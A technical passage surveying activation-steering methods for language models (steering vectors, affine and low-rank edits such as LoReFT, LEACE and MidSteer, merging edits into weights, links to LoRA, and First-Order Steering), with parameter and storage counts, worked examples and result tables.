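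These results support making the strength depend on the input, but they do not show that the dependence has to be nonlinear. Suppose the later layers move a coordinate to the nearest of 0, 10 and 20, and the target is 10. For activations that start at −2, 4 and 9, a shift of 3 leaves the one at −2 ending at 0, a shift of 8 sends the one at 9 to 20, and no fixed shift brings all three to 10. A rank-one affine edit that sets the coordinate to 10 works for all three. Such an edit would fail if the position of the target basin changed with the input in a way no linear function could match. The basin method handles that case by searching separately for each activation, and it does not change activations already in the Chinese basin. Finlayson and colleagues compared it only with fixed strengths, not with an affine edit.

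Basins may also matter less for whole replies than for single tokens, because sharp changes at individual tokens could average out over a long reply. When Ong and colleagues increased the steering strength within the range that kept text fluent, ratings of most behaviours changed almost linearly. They detected curvature for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance, and the curvature was small.

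## Parameters, data, computation and the link to weight updates

A more flexible edit is worth using only if it improves steering enough to justify the extra storage, computation and fitting. At one layer, a full affine map has about 4,000 times as many parameters as a steering vector, but a map of rank 1 to 4 has only two to eight times as many.

### Numbers stored and multiplications per token

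The table gives the counts for one layer with d = 4,096.

| Edit | Numbers stored | Multiplications per edited token |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 0 |
| Diagonal affine map | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Rank-one affine map, such as LEACE for one binary concept | 8,193 | 8,192 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 32,772 | 32,768 |
| Full affine map | 16,781,312 | 16,777,216 |

Applying a steering vector takes only additions if the engineer multiplies it by its strength beforehand. LoReFT stores two 4 × 4,096 matrices, R and W, and a four-entry vector, b. If W − R is computed in advance, LoReFT uses 16,384 multiplications to reduce the activation to four numbers and another 16,384 to map the result back to 4,096 dimensions.

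The matrix A of a low-rank edit also has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the edit saves storage and computation only if the engineer never writes A out. In the factored form A = I + UVᵀ, the engineer stores only U and V, computes the k numbers Vᵀh, and adds U(Vᵀh) to h. For example, with k = 1, if u = (1, 2, 0), v = (0, 1, 1) and h = (3, 4, 5), then vᵀh = 9 and the edit adds (9, 18, 0). The saving disappears at k = d/2, where U and V together have as many entries as A.

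None of these edits adds much computation to a large model. A layer of LLaMA-7B, where d = 4,096, has about 202 million weights and uses each once per token. LoReFT at rank 4 adds about 0.02% to that computation, and only for the few prompt tokens it edits, while a full map adds about 8%. The edits differ more in how much storage they need. At 16 bits per number, edits for 500 concepts at 32 layers take 131 MB as steering vectors, about 1 GB as rank-4 LoReFT edits and 537 GB as full maps.

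Extra parameters do not always improve steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single vector with a rank-4 LoReFT edit at four layers, both trained with the same preference objective, RePS. On AxBench concepts from layer 20, LoReFT scored 0.81 and the vector 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-3-27B, LoReFT scored 0.44 and the vector 1.27. Wu and colleagues suggest a more thorough search over settings might have helped LoReFT, but they had already used 168 training runs for each combination of method and objective in the larger models. Hsu and colleagues likewise found that raising the rank of ReFT from 1 to 8 increased average accuracy in only one of four models.

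### Samples for a mean and samples for a covariance

Estimating a mean takes few samples. The typical error in each coordinate is that coordinate's standard deviation divided by √n, so with 100 texts it is a tenth of a standard deviation, regardless of d. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) computed a difference of means from 128 prompts per class.

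A covariance matrix for d = 4,096 has about 8.4 million distinct entries. When n is no larger than d, the sample has zero variance in at least one direction, so the estimated matrix is singular and lacks the inverse that LEACE and MidSteer need.

Suppose d is 2 and the only samples are (0, 0) and (2, 2). The variance is 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), although new texts would probably vary along both. The inverse covariance weights each direction by one over its variance, which is undefined along (1, −1). Two common remedies are a pseudoinverse, which gives directions with no variance a weight of zero, and shrinkage, which adds γI to the covariance so that every direction has a variance of at least γ.

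| Method | Weight along (1, 1) | Weight along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse | 0.5 | Undefined |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, γ = 0.1 | 0.48 | 10 |
| Shrinkage, γ = 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

If shrinkage is too weak, the edit depends heavily on a direction about which the sample contains no information. As shrinkage increases, the weights become nearly equal and LEACE approaches orthogonal ablation. LEACE still equalises the means for any γ above zero, because its formula does so with any invertible estimate of Σ. A poor estimate only makes the edit larger than necessary.

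Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 samples per concept for MidSteer's concept covariances, which are vectors, and 50,000 for the total covariance. In Llama-2-7B, they tried between 100 and 20,000 samples for the total covariance and found little change beyond 5,000. That was the first size they tested above the model's 4,096 dimensions, so the result fits the theory but doesn't show exactly where the threshold is. The total covariance doesn't depend on the concept, so an engineer can compute it once per model and reuse it.

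The penalty λ in ridge regression works like γ. *Iterative matrix steering forcing LLMs to rationalize*, an informal forum post, fits a full affine map on a CPU to replace facts such as what the moon is made of. The model stuttered when the penalty was too small.

### Merging an edit into the weights

Some affine edits have no running cost, because the engineer can build them into the model. Attention and MLP modules end with a linear step, whose output is Mx + c for an input x. Editing that output gives

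A(Mx + c) + b = (AM)x + (Ac + b)

Replacing M with AM and c with Ac + b therefore has the same effect as the edit. Gaintseva and colleagues merge MidSteer into the last projection of each attention module this way.

For example, let M = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and c = (0, 1), and suppose the edit sets the first coordinate to 3, so A = [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and b = (3, 0). The merged matrix is [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and the merged bias is (3, 1). The original weights map the input (2, 1) to (4, 2), which the edit changes to (3, 2). The merged weights map (2, 1) directly to (3, 2).

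Merging requires an edit that is affine and the same for every token. This rules out LoReFT's edits, which apply only to selected prompt tokens, and rotation to a target angle, which is not affine. Merging can also destroy information. In the example, the first row of M cannot be recovered from AM, so undoing the edit requires a copy of the original weights.

### Why a residual-stream edit is not one matrix change

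After a module has added its output to the residual stream, the activation is h + Mx + c. An affine edit at this point gives

Ah + AMx + Ac + b

Changing M and c can produce every term except Ah, because h bypasses the module's weights. Adding a fixed vector is an exception because A = I, so the engineer can store the vector as a bias, provided the model doesn't normalise the module's output before adding it to the stream.

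Changing the matrices that read the residual stream does not solve the problem. A change to the stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at the same time, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out. Later layers also read information that other modules added after the edit, and A should not change that information.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* proves that neither kind of change can replace the other. Suppose a layer computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The inputs 1 and −1 give outputs 2 and −1. Rescaling F changes only the first output, because F(−1) is 0. Multiplying the whole sum by a constant changes both, but the first output is always −2 times the second. An engineer who makes both changes can set the two outputs independently.

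The paper compared linear edits after every layer with LoRA and ReFT, using rank 8 for all three. The table shows average accuracy on six reasoning tasks, in percentage points relative to full finetuning.

| Method | Share of parameters | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.41–0.45% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT | 0.04% | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Linear edit | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

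The linear edit performed nearly as well as full finetuning with about a tenth as many parameters as LoRA, though LoRA did better on Qwen. The linear edit, like DiReFT, is no more expressive than LoReFT at the same rank, so its lead over ReFT probably comes from training and the choice of tokens.

Combining LoRA with an activation edit helped less than one might expect from the theory. With the two constrained to perpendicular subspaces, the combination beat the best single method in three of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points, and tied in two.

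### The link to LoRA

LoRA replaces a weight matrix M with M + UVᵀ, which changes the module's output for input x by U(Vᵀx). This change has the same form as a low-rank activation edit, but it depends on the module's input instead of its output. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 4 has 32,768 parameters, almost exactly as many as LoReFT. LoRA usually uses more parameters in total because engineers apply it to several matrices per layer.

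Every merged edit of rank k is also a LoRA update of rank at most k, plus a change in bias, because it changes M by UVᵀM = U(MᵀV)ᵀ. However, some LoRA updates can't be written as merged edits. For example, the last MLP matrix in LLaMA-7B maps 11,008 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so some differences between inputs are lost in the output. A LoRA update can depend on those differences, but an edit to the output can't.

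A similar correspondence holds for a matrix N that multiplies an edited activation, since N(h + UVᵀh + b) = Nh + (NU)(Vᵀh) + Nb. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a version of this for a method that steers SAE features, assuming the edit is locally linear. Each matrix that multiplies the edited activation needs its own update.

In the other direction, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn steering vectors into rank-one weight edits for selected components without any training.

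### What a rank-one update does inside attention

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a 2026 paper, examines when a weight update produces the fixed direction that a steering vector assumes. It uses linear attention, a simplified form without the usual normalisation of the attention scores. Each token i has a query qᵢ, a key kⱼ measures the relevance of each token j, and the output matrix O writes the result to the residual stream:

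output for token i = O Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ, where sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀkⱼ

The queries, keys and values v are linear functions of the tokens' activations x. The table shows how the output changes when training adds a rank-one matrix abᵀ to one of the four weight matrices.

| Matrix updated | Change in the output | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Output | a × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(bᵀvⱼ) | Always a |
| Value | Oa × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(bᵀxⱼ) | Always Oa |
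| Query | (bᵀxᵢ) × Σⱼ (aᵀkⱼ)Ovⱼ | Depends on the context |
| Key | (aᵀqᵢ) × Σⱼ (bᵀxⱼ)Ovⱼ | Depends on the context |

In the first two rows, the sum is a single number, so the update can change only the size and sign of the shift. In the last two, the sum combines vectors from the context, so the direction of the shift can also depend on the context. For example, suppose Ov is (1, 0) for one token and (0, 1) for another. The same query update shifts the output along (1, 0) in a context where it increases attention to the first token, and along (0, 1) in a context where it increases attention to the second.

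An update to the value or output matrix therefore resembles a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The paper's experiments are consistent with the proof for these matrices. Query and key updates produced shifts that were less concentrated in one direction and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, the combined effect was not the sum of the effects of the two kinds of update.

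The argument for values and outputs also applies to one head of ordinary attention, because the attention weights depend only on queries and keys. With several heads, a value update can produce a different direction in each head. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives a related result for a fixed vector added to every token's value. Ordinary attention weights sum to 1, so the vector passes through the head unchanged, whichever tokens the head attends to.

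*MetaSteer* (2026) trains low-rank updates to all four attention matrices. Changing both the query q and the key k adds three terms to each attention score, (Δq)ᵀk, qᵀΔk and (Δq)ᵀΔk. These terms depend on the context, so the same weight update can produce a different edit in each context.

### First-Order Steering: from a weight update to a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert trained LoRA updates into steering vectors. Their aim is to combine behaviours, which weight updates often do better than steering vectors. The method has four steps:

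1. Train one LoRA update per behaviour and multiply each by a strength s.
2. At the chosen layer, compute the derivative of the activation with respect to each strength at s = 0. This is the direction in which the activation starts to move as the update is switched on.
3. Average the derivatives over many prompts to get one fixed vector per behaviour.
4. Add the vectors to the activation, each multiplied by its strength.

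The approximation has two sources of error, curvature and variation between prompts. If a coordinate is 2 + 3s + 0.5s², the method uses 2 + 3s, which is too low by 0.5 at s = 1 and by 2 at s = 2. If the derivative is 3 for one prompt and 5 for another, the method uses the average, 4, which is wrong for both. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors and introduce HeRD-Merging, which adds trained corrections for combinations of behaviours and scales them to keep the errors small.

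The three styles tested were elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. For each style, GPT-5.5 rewrote about 10,000 conversations as training data. Each model then wrote 100 replies for each of the eight possible combinations of styles, and classifiers checked whether the requested styles were present. The table shows the average success rate in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B |
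|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five other steering methods, one layer | 25.4 | 39.2 | 31.3 |
| First-order, simple sum of updates, one layer | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 |
| First-order, HeRD-Merging, one layer | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| First-order, HeRD-Merging, all layers | 81.2 | 35.4 | 34.3 |
| HeRD-Merging applied to the weights, all layers | 92.4 | 78.9 | 68.5 |

The large advantage over other steering methods comes almost entirely from Qwen. The last two rows show how much of the effect is lost in the conversion to vectors, because both use updates trained at all layers. The vectors kept most of the effect in Qwen but lost about half or more in the other two models. For analogies in Gemma, the success rate fell from 61.5% with the weight updates to 0.3% with the vectors. The other steering methods used settings from their original papers, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap. The classifiers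 checked only for style, so a reply could count as a success without answering the question well.

### Fitting, switching and combining

The table compares the resource requirements for one concept at one layer, with d = 4,096 and 16 bits per number. The LoRA entry is for one square matrix.

| Edit | Fitting | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Run the model on the contrasting texts | 8 KB |
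| MidSteer, one pair of concepts | About one minute, plus up to 30 minutes once per model | 16 KB |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | Gradient descent | 66 KB |
| LoRA, rank 4 | Gradient descent | 66 KB |
| First-Order Steering | LoRA training, then derivatives over many prompts | 8 KB |

MidSteer's times are for Qwen2.5-14B on one H100 processor, with 1,000 prompts per concept and a total covariance estimated from 50,000 samples. First-Order Steering's edit is as small as a difference of means, but the method is the most demanding in the table to fit. Kunda and colleagues acknowledge the compute and data it requires as a practical limitation.

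Separate edits are more convenient than merged ones for switching between concepts. *From Weights to Activations* treats local, reversible change without parameter updates as the distinguishing feature of steering. A server can add a different vector for each user's request while all requests share one copy of the weights. Wu and colleagues note that merging is impractical when a server needs many different LoRA updates, and that swapping unmerged ones adds computation during generation. A merged model applies the same edit to every request, so merging suits a permanent edit such as a safety policy.

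Steering vectors are also the simplest edits to combine, because the engineer can add them in any order, although their effects on behaviour may interfere. The order matters for affine maps. Suppose one edit sets the first coordinate to 3 and another adds the first coordinate to the second. Starting from (1, 1), applying them in that order gives (3, 4), while the reverse order gives (3, 2).

Adding the two corrections, instead of applying the maps one after the other, makes the result independent of order but counts any shared direction twice. If both edits ablate the same direction, the sum reverses the sign of the component along it instead of removing it. Orthogonalising the directions first avoids this, as it does with overlapping SAE directions.
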